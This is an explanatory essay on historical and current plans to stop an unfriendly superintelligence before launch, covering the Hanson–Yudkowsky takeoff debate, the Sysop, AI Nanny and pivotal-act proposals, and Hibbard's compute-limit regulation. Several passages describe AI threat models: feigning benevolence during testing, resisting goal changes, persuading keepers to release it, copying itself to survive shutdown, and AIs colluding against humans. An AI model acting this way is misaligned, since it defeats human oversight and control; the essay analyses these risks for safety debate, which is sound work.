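# Plans for stopping an unfriendly superintelligence before it is launched

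## What it means to stop a superintelligence before launch

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since about 2000, a group of writers, at first very small, has asked what people could do if someone were about to create a superintelligence that would not serve human interests. The question assumes that at some point people lose the ability to stop the AI reliably. "Launch" means that point, whether or not the AI is on sale as a product. Stopping a superintelligence before launch means intervening while intervention still works.

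The discussion began on mailing lists. A participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, traces it to the Extropians list of the late 1990s, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, wrote there about "shock levels", a scale of how far an idea lies beyond what its hearer is used to. Yudkowsky then started a separate list for the most extreme ideas and called it SL4, for Shock Level 4. Its first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the organisation around Yudkowsky's work, followed on 27 July, by the date in the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. (It took that later name in 2013.)

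The philosopher Nick Bostrom led Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky spun off the forum LessWrong from it in February 2009. These circles overlapped a good deal. Hanson was a research associate at Bostrom's institute, and Yudkowsky (2008) wrote a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that Bostrom co-edited. Writers who agreed in the early literature had often read each other's drafts, so their agreement should count for somewhat less than agreement among strangers.

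### Unfriendly AI

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined a Friendly AI as one that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and whose actions benefit people without harming them and continue to do so however capable it becomes. An unfriendly AI is a powerful AI whose goals do not include human welfare, whether or not its makers meant any harm.

An AI does not have to be malicious to count as unfriendly. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that controls a city's traffic and treats fast journeys as good in themselves. It might start running over pedestrians to raise speeds because nothing in its goals counts against doing so. Yudkowsky thought that actual hostility would be surprising. A person who gets punched in the nose wants to hit back because humans evolved that reflex. A young AI without that history would more likely conclude that it should stand somewhere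 else next time. To decide on its own to retaliate, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate and that hitting back changes how attackers behave later.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) gave the best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. It would also resist any attempt to give it a different goal, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

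Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argue in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligence could take the scarce resources people need to survive. With access to data networks and robots, it could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If it had uses for that energy that served its goals better than keeping people alive, people would probably not survive. Yudkowsky and colleagues also argue that because an AI cannot pursue its goals if people destroy it, an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it was powerful enough not to need to. If this is right, good behaviour during testing is weak evidence that an AI is safe, and a plan that relies on seeing a hostile act first would act too late.

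Hanson asked why anyone should assume that an AI not specifically designed to be friendly would be thoroughly selfish. His objection has some force, because the 2010 argument depends on an AI that pursues some goal more or less without limit, and the argument's support for expecting such AIs was theoretical.

People could build an unfriendly superintelligence without being villains. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky described looking back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and seeing that they would have been fatal if they had worked at all. He had meant well and had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed. He decided that only a refusal to proceed until he knew it was safe could have saved him. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, replied in the comments that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building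 the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on solving Friendliness before building was unlikely to finish first. Another commenter answered that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Both commenters were sincere, and a project that someone wants to stop may well consist of people who think as Legg did.

### The intelligence explosion, and why there might be no recall

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine clever enough to design machines could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on until human intelligence was far behind. He called this an intelligence explosion. If one happens, it will be when AIs do the work of improving AI.

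Yudkowsky and colleagues described two opposing effects on the pace of an AI's self-improvement. Each improvement makes the AI a better researcher, which speeds up the next one, but the easy improvements come first, so each further one takes more work. The researchers expected the first effect to be stronger, partly because they thought software was the bottleneck. By the time someone wrote the right program, they thought, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it.

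Yudkowsky's illustration was a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the labourer moves at a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly. If the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. Now let *x* be an AI's capability, and suppose that it improves itself at the rate d*x*/d*t* = *kx*ᵃ. The type of growth depends on *a*, which nobody had measured in 2008. With *a* below 1, returns diminish and percentage growth keeps slowing. With *a* equal to 1, growth is exponential. With *a* above 1, *x* reaches infinity in a finite time. No physical system can do that, but its growth would look like an explosion until some other limit took hold.

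The claim that a launched superintelligence could not be recalled is separate from the claim about speed. Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might well have no rival, and could use persuasion, better planning, or weapons good enough to disarm a nuclear power to block any attempt to interfere with its top goal. Software is also easy to copy, so shutting down one computer might not remove it. Even a superintelligence on an isolated machine with only a text channel might talk its keepers into letting it out. As "preliminary experimental evidence" for this, Bostrom cited Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, a role-playing exercise in which a human played the AI. The experiment is therefore evidence about human gatekeepers, and rather weak evidence about anything else.

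Yudkowsky treated the loss of the off switch partly as a conservative engineering assumption. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's income should assume light traffic, but the engineer designing it should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy lorries. Similarly, a designer of Friendly AI should not count on someone pulling the plug if the first version goes wrong. The rule is hard to fault as guidance for designers, but an outsider can't use it to judge how long shutting the AI down will remain possible, which depends on how the AI's abilities grow.

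### One project or a whole economy

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated how an AI takeoff would unfold in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. ("Foom" is their word for a very rapid takeoff.) They agreed that AI could one day transform the world quickly but disagreed about whether the growth would be local, meaning that one project could leave everyone else behind.

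Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI could surpass humans quickly. He argued that intelligence depends mostly on a mind's design, which a few insights can improve a great deal. A chimpanzee's brain has about a quarter the volume of a human's, yet four chimpanzees together cannot match one person's intelligence. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and human reasoning has many visible flaws, so there should be plenty of room for minds better than ours. He expected an AI's self-improvement to die out unless the AI passed some threshold, after which it would improve rapidly on its own. A processor running at two billion cycles per second gets through about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why a takeoff should last a length of time that feels natural to people. He did not insist on a week, and wrote that his argument would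 still hold if the takeoff lasted two years.

Hanson answered from the history of growth. In the 1960s the engineer Douglas Engelbart set up something close to a human version of Yudkowsky's scenario, with a gifted team building computer tools to help them build better ones. They demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had scattered. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. Hanson expected AI likewise to improve mainly by accumulating content, much of it shared among developers, with leaks and common standards keeping the leaders close together. Even if twenty deep insights each doubled a system's effectiveness, Hanson calculated, the combined gain would be about a millionfold, which Hanson judged nowhere near enough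 to take over the world.

Yudkowsky's replies varied in strength. When accused of predicting growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week, he said he had in mind some years of work up to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had advanced nanotechnology. This claim is more modest and harder to refute. He said the output of Engelbart's team had fed back too weakly into the team's own ability to improve, which is plausible but leaves open how strong the feedback in an AI would be. His best point was that even if no AI outpaces the others, as in Hanson's world, all of them together may outpace people, and might then find it easy to agree to do without us. Hanson thought the AIs would hesitate to damage the institutions that kept the peace among them.

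The two pictures lead to very different plans. If Yudkowsky was right, the danger would come from one project, perhaps a small and obscure one, and a single well-timed stop could prevent the catastrophe, at least until the next team got as far. But there might be little or no warning. Hanson summed up the fear as an AI growing from unnoticed to unstoppable within weeks, with no stage at which others could see it and it was still weak enough to destroy. If Hanson was right, there would be such a stage, and there would be time for ordinary measures such as liability, insurance and safety tests. Stopping any one project would then achieve little, because competitors with much the same technology would be close behind.

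Hanson and Yudkowsky anticipated much of the later debate in a short exchange. Hanson remarked that in a two-year takeoff, an AI that became visible after one year "might give the world a year to destroy it." Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard of. The time available to stop a project therefore depends on how long it stays hidden as well as on the speed of the takeoff.

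### Launch then and now

In early accounts, launch was a distinct event. Yudkowsky's default scenario in 2001 was a single "seed AI", a program designed for self-improvement, which its programmers would write and then switch on. On the assumptions he thought a careful designer should make, it might become a superintelligence within weeks or even hours. To prevent the launch, someone had to reach the programmers before they ran the program.

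AI companies today start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers show the network a piece of text, compare its guess at the next fragment with the real one, and adjust every parameter slightly to improve the guess. They repeat this trillions of times. In further training, the network attempts tasks and the computers reinforce whatever worked. Nobody specifies the resulting abilities in advance, and the developers find out what they have made by testing it.

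The computing power this takes is called compute, and it is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that the main phase of training takes six FLOP for each parameter and each fragment of text, about two to make the guess and four to work out the correction. A network of 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion fragments would therefore take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Nvidia H100 is the AI chip commonly used as a yardstick, with other chips counted in "H100-equivalents". It can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so 20,000 of them would need about 87 days. A project of that size is much easier to notice than a programmer with a clever idea, and most current proposals for finding a dangerous project start from this fact.

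The moment of launch is much less clear in such a process than it was with the seed program. The company saves copies of the network throughout training. It tests some of them, gives the better ones to its staff, often to help write the software for the next model, and later releases a version to the public. For most of that time it can halt the run, delete the copies or cut the power. The company might lose reliable control of an AI while the AI practises tasks during training, while it works inside the company with access to the company's computers, or when someone steals or publishes the parameters and copies spread. Public release could come after all of these, so a rule that applies only at release may apply too late.

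Running a network also takes far less computation than training it. Each fragment of text requires about two FLOP per parameter, so the cluster in the example could in principle produce eight million fragments a second, or run 160,000 copies at 50 fragments a second each. Real systems produce less, but the hardware surplus that Yudkowsky and colleagues expected in 2010 now arises almost automatically, because anyone who can train such a network already owns enough machines to run many copies of it.

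The record so far is mixed on the 2008 dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Several companies build similar systems from similar methods and large bodies of data, and ideas pass quickly between them, much as Hanson expected. The need for enormous computing clusters also makes it less likely that a small, hidden team could pull ahead. But Yudkowsky placed the critical point at the stage when AIs can do most of the work of improving AI, and a close race up to that stage does not show that it will stay close afterward.

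Any plan to stop a project before launch needs a way to detect it, enough time to act, and someone with the authority to order a stop and the capacity to carry it out. Some writers propose that a careful team build a safe AI first and use it to stop other projects. Others look to regulation, to a treaty that halts or slows development, or to states that use force or threats against each other's projects. A further question is what private people can do short of violence, and some critics reject any pre-emptive stop.

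## Build a safe AI first and let it stop the others

The Singularity Institute's original plan was based on the belief that nobody can police every AI project forever. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published an essay urging humanity to give up several dangerous technologies. Joy repeatedly wrote that "we" must relinquish them, and Yudkowsky replied in *Creating Friendly AI* that humanity had no such "we". At most, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI. Computers would keep getting cheaper, putting AI within reach of the countries that had refused to join, then of small factions, and eventually of one programmer in a basement. He thought a ban would give the lead to the people least likely to care about safety, and he expected regulation to do little better.

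Yudkowsky wanted a careful team to build the first capable AI and make it friendly. The AI would then prevent dangerous successors by finding and stopping other projects, faster than any government could and for as long as necessary, so the team would have to succeed only once. In 2010, he and his colleagues were still presenting Friendly AI as the alternative to the global restrictions Joy had proposed.

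### The Sysop

Yudkowsky described a superintelligence that would manage everything physical in the solar system, much as an operating system manages a computer. He called it a "sysop", after the system operators who ran computer bulletin boards, and described it as a living peace treaty that could enforce its own terms. People could ask it for almost anything, including an upgrade to superintelligence, but it would refuse to kill anyone for them or to give them more than their share of resources. Most of the time nobody would notice it, but a resident who tried to turn some private property into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error.

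The argument for a Sysop grew out of Yudkowsky's complaint about Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in many independent, peaceful communities. He asked why the peace would last. If each new superintelligence founds a community under its own rules, most of them may be good, but sooner or later one will be an aggressor and consume everyone who is not already behind another superintelligence's defences. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If defence turns out to be stronger than attack, a cruel ruler could torture trillions of minds behind walls that nobody could breach. A single operating system underneath all the communities would prevent both the aggression and the torture.

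In the card argument, if each new superintelligence has an independent chance *p* of being catastrophic, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, that is about 37 per cent after a hundred and under 1 per cent after five hundred. But this assumes that *p* stays constant. If the risk started at 1 per cent and halved with each new AI, the total risk would never reach 2 per cent. So the case for a Sysop depends on whether later builders learn from earlier ones quickly enough, and on whether one mistake is fatal to everybody.

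Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI, not its programmers, to decide whether it should become a Sysop, given its values and the facts. He wrote that if someone showed the card problem to be unreal, his reason for expecting a Sysop would disappear. He also thought the usual fear of concentrated power was misplaced here, because humans evolved to abuse power and an AI without that history need not. This argument addresses the worry that power would corrupt a good AI, but not the risk that an AI's goals were slightly wrong from the start. If a Sysop had such goals, no rival could correct it, because the design leaves it without one.

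The public had very little part in the plan. If a project was in the middle of a sudden takeoff and society was not ready to take the news calmly, Yudkowsky wanted the project to call the institute's specialist on Friendliness. He wanted the specialist to tell no one else, not even him. Most people would have learned only afterward that an AI was running their world.

### What one team could do alone

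Yudkowsky made the strategic case more carefully in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He had a full draft ready two years before the book came out (Yudkowsky 2006), and when he announced it, he asked people to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to the new text.

The chapter sorts strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group defects. A majority strategy needs the cooperation of most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature or the countries in the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to complete a particular task. Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies were unworkable. Majority strategies sometimes succeed, given decades of work and some luck, though he warned that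 history books mostly cover the movements that won. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

Which of these strategies can work depends on facts about AI that nobody can choose. If the first AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself, and a majority of friendly AIs can protect people from an unfriendly minority, then a majority strategy is enough. In that case, a law that penalised researchers whose AIs caused harm would be useful even if a few people ignored it. If a single friendly AI working with human institutions could hold off any number of unfriendly ones, a local strategy would work and be fairly easy.

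Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought the first AI to pass some threshold, such as being able to sustain its own improvement, would probably decide the outcome for everyone. An unfriendly one could destroy humanity, and a friendly one could keep any rival from appearing. One team could therefore save the world, but it would have to get Friendly AI right on the first try, before anyone with lower standards reached the threshold. In a worse scenario, one AI could destroy humanity, but no friendly AI could stop people from building more. In that case, only unanimous restraint would help, and he regarded that world as doomed. AIs that kept their own growth within a fixed limit would not help either, unless they could restrain the AIs that had no limit.

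He also argued that preparing for a sudden jump in intelligence is safer than planning for slow growth. If a team prepares for a jump and none comes, its technical work is still useful for making most AIs friendly. If people plan for slow growth and the jump does come, they all die. This is a good reason to do the research early but a weaker reason to try to be first, because in a world of slow growth a team that hurries to build AI is one more competitor in the race.

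### The AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had praised Yudkowsky's 2001 work as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in many years, and later served as the Singularity Institute's director of research. His own proposal was more modest than a Sysop. In "Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?" (2012), Goertzel suggested building a limited AI whose main job would be to hold off superintelligence while people worked out how to create it well. (The Singularity is the arrival of intelligence greater than human.)

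The Nanny would be smarter than people, perhaps by as much as people are smarter than apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, online and in the physical world, and would control a great many robots. With these it could find and prevent technologies that threatened its mission. Goertzel also wanted it to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary goods.

He proposed that the Nanny have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, and doing anything that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also have to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its instructions, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

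Imposing each limit requires solving much of the original problem. The Nanny needs an accurate model of human judgement to know what most people would oppose if they were informed. Its builders must also define "increasing its own intelligence" so well that a mind cleverer than theirs finds no way around the definition, and they must keep its goals from changing for two centuries. People around the Singularity Institute called tasks like these "FAI-complete", meaning that anyone who could do them could probably build a Friendly AI as well.

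Goertzel could fairly reply that this slightly overstates the difficulty, because a Nanny has to be right about fewer things than a Sysop and does not have to settle the whole future. But an AI strong enough to stop every other project is also strong enough to stop people from repairing it, so its makers get little benefit from the smaller job if they make a mistake. Also, a world that had agreed to the surveillance of every laboratory would already have most of what it needed to enforce a ban with ordinary inspectors.

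### Pivotal acts

By the 2010s Yudkowsky and his colleagues were discussing such plans under the more general name "pivotal act". Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a website that explained their ideas, defines the term as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021 researchers were using it for events that ensure a good outcome or make one much more likely. In arguments about stopping dangerous projects, it usually refers more narrowly to an action by the first team with a powerful AI that prevents everyone else from launching an unfriendly one.

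The entry returns to the deck of cards, now with red aces for good superintelligences and black aces for bad ones. A joker that permanently stopped the deal would be pivotal, as would a card that changed the remaining aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be welcome but not pivotal. Arbital gives the example of an AI that copies fifty researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher would have 10,000 years to work on AI safety in one calendar year, so they would no longer be short of time, though they might still fail.

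The concept was meant to set a requirement for research on limited AI. Google Maps is safe, but nobody can use it to prevent a catastrophe. The designer of a limited AI therefore has to name a task big enough to change the situation and narrow enough that an AI built only for it would be much safer than a general one.

In June 2022 Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that no task easy enough for a weak, safe AI would stop others from building a dangerous one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) AI chips are widespread and researchers keep publishing better methods, so restraint by the leading companies only delays the danger. He guessed that two years after the leader became able to destroy the world, five others would be too. A team that builds a weak, safe AI therefore prevents nothing unless it uses that AI for some act large enough to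 stop the rest.

His usual example was disabling all the world's AI chips. He said that he did not advocate this. He used it as a mild overestimate of the power required, because the acts he took seriously were too far outside acceptable opinion to discuss. He reasoned that if an AI too weak to be dangerous could do the job, people could find a way to do it now. A useful AI would therefore have to be able to do things its makers could not have worked out themselves, and it would have to be safe the first time they ran it at full strength.

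That last argument is a little hasty. People sometimes fail to act because they disagree or lack proof, and a modest AI could change either without inventing anything beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky dismissed AI-assisted persuasion as pleasant but insufficient. Whether it is insufficient depends on how governments respond to evidence, which was much of what his critics wanted to discuss.

### Critch's objections and the replies

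Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley who had earlier worked at MIRI, had already criticized the idea in April, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He had heard dozens of people argue that AGI could cause human extinction, that if the first safe project lets others continue then one of them probably will cause it, and that the first project should therefore use its AI to shut the others down by force. Critch accepted nearly all of the premises but rejected the conclusion, because he thought a company does not have to stop the others itself. In his view, it will probably develop surprising capabilities on the way to AGI, and it can show these to influential outsiders who can help bring in regulation.

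He thought the intention alone would do damage years before anyone acted on it. A team that plans to overpower its competitors must hire people who are comfortable with that, and they will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions. As the team grows, its members will start to suspect each other of disloyalty. Staff who leave will carry the plan to competitors, who will have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety. All of them will then race harder and take more risks. If the team does get a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it quickly before someone stops it, and the AI may be deceiving its makers.

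Critch agreed that humanity should have some emergency means of shutting down an AI that was getting out of control, but he objected to AI developers preparing to do this on their own authority. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published that June, he added that he did not oppose a large change of course for humanity, but wanted many institutions and countries to bring it about. He distrusted any plan to get the whole change from one actor. His example of such a change was a much more secure internet with a distributed system for shutting down equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI.

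Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Critch's second post that this seemed less frightening only because it was vague. Someone would have to monitor every computer in the world, he argued, and he asked what would happen to countries that refused, who would control the enforcers, and how anyone would keep them friendly to the public. He had chosen his own blunt example so that people could see what they were discussing. His questions are fair, and every enforcement plan has to address them, but they do not show that a private company and a group of accountable governments would have equal standing to use force.

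In a longer reply in the same thread, a commenter argued that a project that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but its refusal may make a disaster more likely overall. The commenter compared this to American regulators blocking Covid tests early in the pandemic, which spared people bad tests but left them with too few. The commenter also argued that if a pivotal act might turn out to be necessary, making the subject shameful would leave people unprepared, and someone might improvise one at the last minute. A critic replied that the concept narrows people's thinking because it leaves out the many small changes that could together alter the outcome. He put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at perhaps 2 to 5 per cent.

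Another commenter had doubted that governments would act on demonstrations of danger, since they had not banned gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in the laboratory. Looking back later at *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the same commenter acknowledged that governments had moved slightly closer to banning AI advances over the previous year, though there was still no ban and none seemed likely. This is slight evidence for Critch's route. His predictions about pivotal act intentions are harder to check, because he wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to have such intentions.

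### Winning the race with extra work to do

For this plan to work, the careful team has to build its AI first, even though it has more to do than its competitors. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought this handicap would be small. He predicted that even a project in a great hurry would spend at least ten times as many hours on the rest of the AI as on making it friendly, and that differences in funding and talent would matter more.

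He allowed an exception. With enough computing power, developers could let a program search for a working mind instead of designing one. Safety might then take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skipped it would win. He wrote that humanity might survive this with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred. Modern training searches through billions of parameters for whatever performs well. This differs from the simulated evolution he had in mind, but it puts today's companies uncomfortably close to his exception.

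Yudkowsky (2004) wrote in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a team must finish all the safety work before anyone else builds a self-improving AI. Legg, commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, inferred that such a team would probably lose. In a 2022 reply to Critch, a supporter of pivotal acts expected cautious projects to be at "a major speed disadvantage" and therefore opposed giving them any further hurdles that were not essential to safety.

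The plan works only if *S* + *A* is less than *L*, where *L* is the team's lead if it did no extra safety work, *S* is the time that work takes, and *A* is the time its AI needs to stop the others. *AGI Ruin* says the gap before someone else destroys the world is usually between six months and three years. It also estimates that researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple methods that really work. Yudkowsky did not expect them to finish in time without that textbook, so the plan fails by his own estimates.

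Pausing to check the AI uses up the same lead. In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed that a self-improving program which normally made 1,000 improvements a day should stop and call its programmers after making 50,000 that nobody had reviewed. The precaution was sensible and would have taken little work. But he added that a team with a shorter lead would have to resume sooner, so the pause would be shortest in a close race, when people were most likely to have made mistakes.

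A team could try to increase *L* by keeping its methods secret, though secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking its work. It could use early AIs to speed up the safety research, if it could trust their results. Or its rivals could agree to stand down. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to assist it instead. Rivals would have to believe that the leader's AI is safe, but from outside, a team preparing to stop everyone else looks much the same whether its AI is safe or not.

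### Who still holds the plan

MIRI has abandoned this plan. In a January 2024 strategy update, it said alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it moved its main effort to policy and public communication. Yudkowsky now wants an international treaty to halt development. He still believes someone must prevent every dangerous launch, but he no longer expects a friendly AI to be available to do it.

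Some AI companies still hold milder versions of this plan. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI, has argued since 2023 that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier, and was still building frontier models in 2026. It hopes to influence rivals and governments by example and research, and has not proposed to shut anyone down. "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further. It proposes that a coalition of democracies use a lead in AI to gain military superiority and then offer other countries a share of the benefits for joining. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, set out to build a superintelligence as its only product while keeping safety ahead of capability. In late 2025 Sutskever said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so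 that people could see what was coming.

The closest recent counterpart to the Sysop appears in *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It has two endings. In the one where humanity survives, the leading American company slows down long enough to make its AI safe, and American and Chinese AIs then design a joint successor to enforce a treaty between the two countries. A small committee controls the American AI, and the Chinese AI betrays its own government during the negotiations. The writers presented this ending as a possibility and did not recommend it.

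## Regulate AI projects: the proposals of 2003 to 2013

Yudkowsky and his colleagues wanted to build the safe AI themselves, but some readers of SL4 thought that elected governments should control AI projects. In May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged them to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable," that would make a safe outcome more likely if a government tried to enforce it. He wrote that no advocate of regulation had yet met this challenge. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, answered three days later in a message headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Hibbard (2003) admitted to having no practical experience of politics or law enforcement, then proposed a rule and a way to police it.

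### Hibbard's draft

Hibbard's proposed rule covered any machine that could perform at least *N* operations per second and whose responses changed over time through learning. Such a machine would be allowed only one initial value, human happiness. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the machine would learn to do whatever that program scored highly. Hibbard guessed that *N* should be about 10¹⁵, high enough to leave most ordinary computing unregulated but low enough that no machine below it could be far more intelligent than humans. Most weather models do not learn, so they would be exempt. Owners of harmless learning programs that needed more computing power than the limit could apply for exemptions, and courts would settle disputes.

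He described a strict version and a looser one. Under the strict version, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build learning machines above the limit. It could run several competing designs, and its huge budget would draw talented people away from illegal work. Under the looser version, the government would also license private projects and place inspectors in their design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were complying.

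Hibbard proposed enforcing regulation through the chips themselves, since chip factories are much rarer than chips. The computer industry was then discussing whether to build copyright protection into every chip, and Hibbard opposed that plan but borrowed the method. Every chip more powerful than *N*/*M*, with *M* at 1,000 or 10,000, would contain a mechanism to detect when it was working in a large cluster on a single tightly connected problem. The chip would then stop unless there was an inspection certificate. The government could also ban open sales of these chips and reserve them for certified server centres.

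The police would use informers to look for illegal projects, since an ambitious project needs many people, and people take bribes and fall out with each other. Treaties would forbid the military use of learning machines above the limit, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would coordinate inspections between countries.

The figures are consistent only if *M* is 1,000. Hibbard wanted ordinary users to be able to buy chips of 10¹² operations per second, which he thought would be plenty for graphics and sound. If *M* is 10,000, the threshold falls to 10¹¹, and those chips would be ten times too powerful for open sale.

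### The limit and today's chips

Hibbard thought that machine intelligence would almost certainly appear first in a large facility, not in a garage. His example was Japan's Earth Simulator, then the world's fastest supercomputer, which ran at 4 × 10¹³ operations per second. A project would have needed 25 such machines to reach his limit. He also expected chips to level off near 10¹² operations per second. If they had, reaching the limit would have taken about a thousand of the best chips working together.

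Computers kept getting faster. One H100 chip reaches about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is the limit Hibbard intended for a roomful of hardware. The draft rule did not specify the precision at which to count operations. The Earth Simulator used more exact 64-bit arithmetic, and at that precision one H100 is roughly as fast as the whole Earth Simulator. A regulator who kept the limit at 10¹⁵ would have to inspect many university departments and small firms. Raising it as chips improved would require some idea of how much computing a dangerous AI needs, and nobody had a good estimate.

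The limit would have covered today's leading AI projects, since a machine running just below it would take about 1,900 years to do the 6 × 10²⁵ operations of the training run described earlier. But Hibbard limited only a machine's speed, and a developer can make up for a slower machine by running it longer. Many recent proposals therefore limit the total number of operations instead.

Hibbard listed several "wild cards" that could upset the plan. Goertzel's AI project, Novamente, might reach human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations per second. Or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers to build an unsafe AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan. Each console could do about 6 × 10⁹ operations per second, so a million of them would reach six times the limit, yet none would be powerful enough to need the detection mechanism. Slow connections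 between the consoles would have wasted most of that power, but the example shows a gap in a rule based on the power of each chip.

Hibbard was more accurate about who would build powerful AI. In the message that had opened the exchange, *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on the $5 billion computers of wealthy organisations rather than researchers' $5,000 desktops, and that the dangerous ones would be able to form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. This fairly describes the companies and chatbots of the 2020s, but at the time many people on the list were still worrying about a lone programmer.

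### A value to write into law

Yudkowsky criticized the prescribed value within hours. He wrote that a drug that made everyone euphoric would satisfy it, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy faces. In his scenario, the AI would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to replace people with mannequins.

Hibbard replied the next day that this described a crude reflex, not intelligence. He said an intelligent machine would learn that people's long-term happiness depends on things like family, freedom, health and useful work. He added that he was moved by the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

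His answer confuses what an AI knows with what it wants. An AI could understand that a mannequin feels nothing and still want more mannequins, if its training had rewarded happy faces. A learning machine need not develop the way human babies do. Babies start with simple pleasures and grow into adults who love their families, but they do so with brains that evolved for family life.

Hibbard, in turn, reasonably objected that the institute's guidelines for Friendly AI used words such as "good" and "valid" without defining them, so an organisation could interpret them however it liked. If both men were right, no legislature in 2003 had a value it could safely write into law.

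### Why the Singularity Institute thought regulation unworkable

Yudkowsky had made the institute's case against regulation in 2001. He predicted that if Congress tried to regulate AI, the rules would be "completely unworkable". The proposals he had heard all demanded some supposedly unbreakable feature, like the laws that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey. He thought such rules appealed to people because they imagined AI as a rebellious human who needed restraining. He expected legislators to choose whatever sounded most plausible to them and force it on the researchers who understood the problem best.

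He argued that a review board would do some good if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, but that it would also impose its ideas on every project more competent than itself. He preferred to rely on the tendency of the brightest researchers to run the most advanced projects, and he expected them to handle safety best. That expectation was probably the weakest step in his argument, because being good at building AI does not guarantee being careful with it, as his own account of his designs from 1997 illustrates.

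Yudkowsky's argument about enforcement was better. He compared a law requiring Friendliness to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is code divided sensibly into separate parts. Programmers who understand the idea will try to do this anyway, and a law can only force the others to write code that looks modular. Similarly, an inspector could check that an AI contained some required component, but not whether its makers had deceived themselves about their own motives while teaching it. Yudkowsky did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and also let a court check whether a project had complied.

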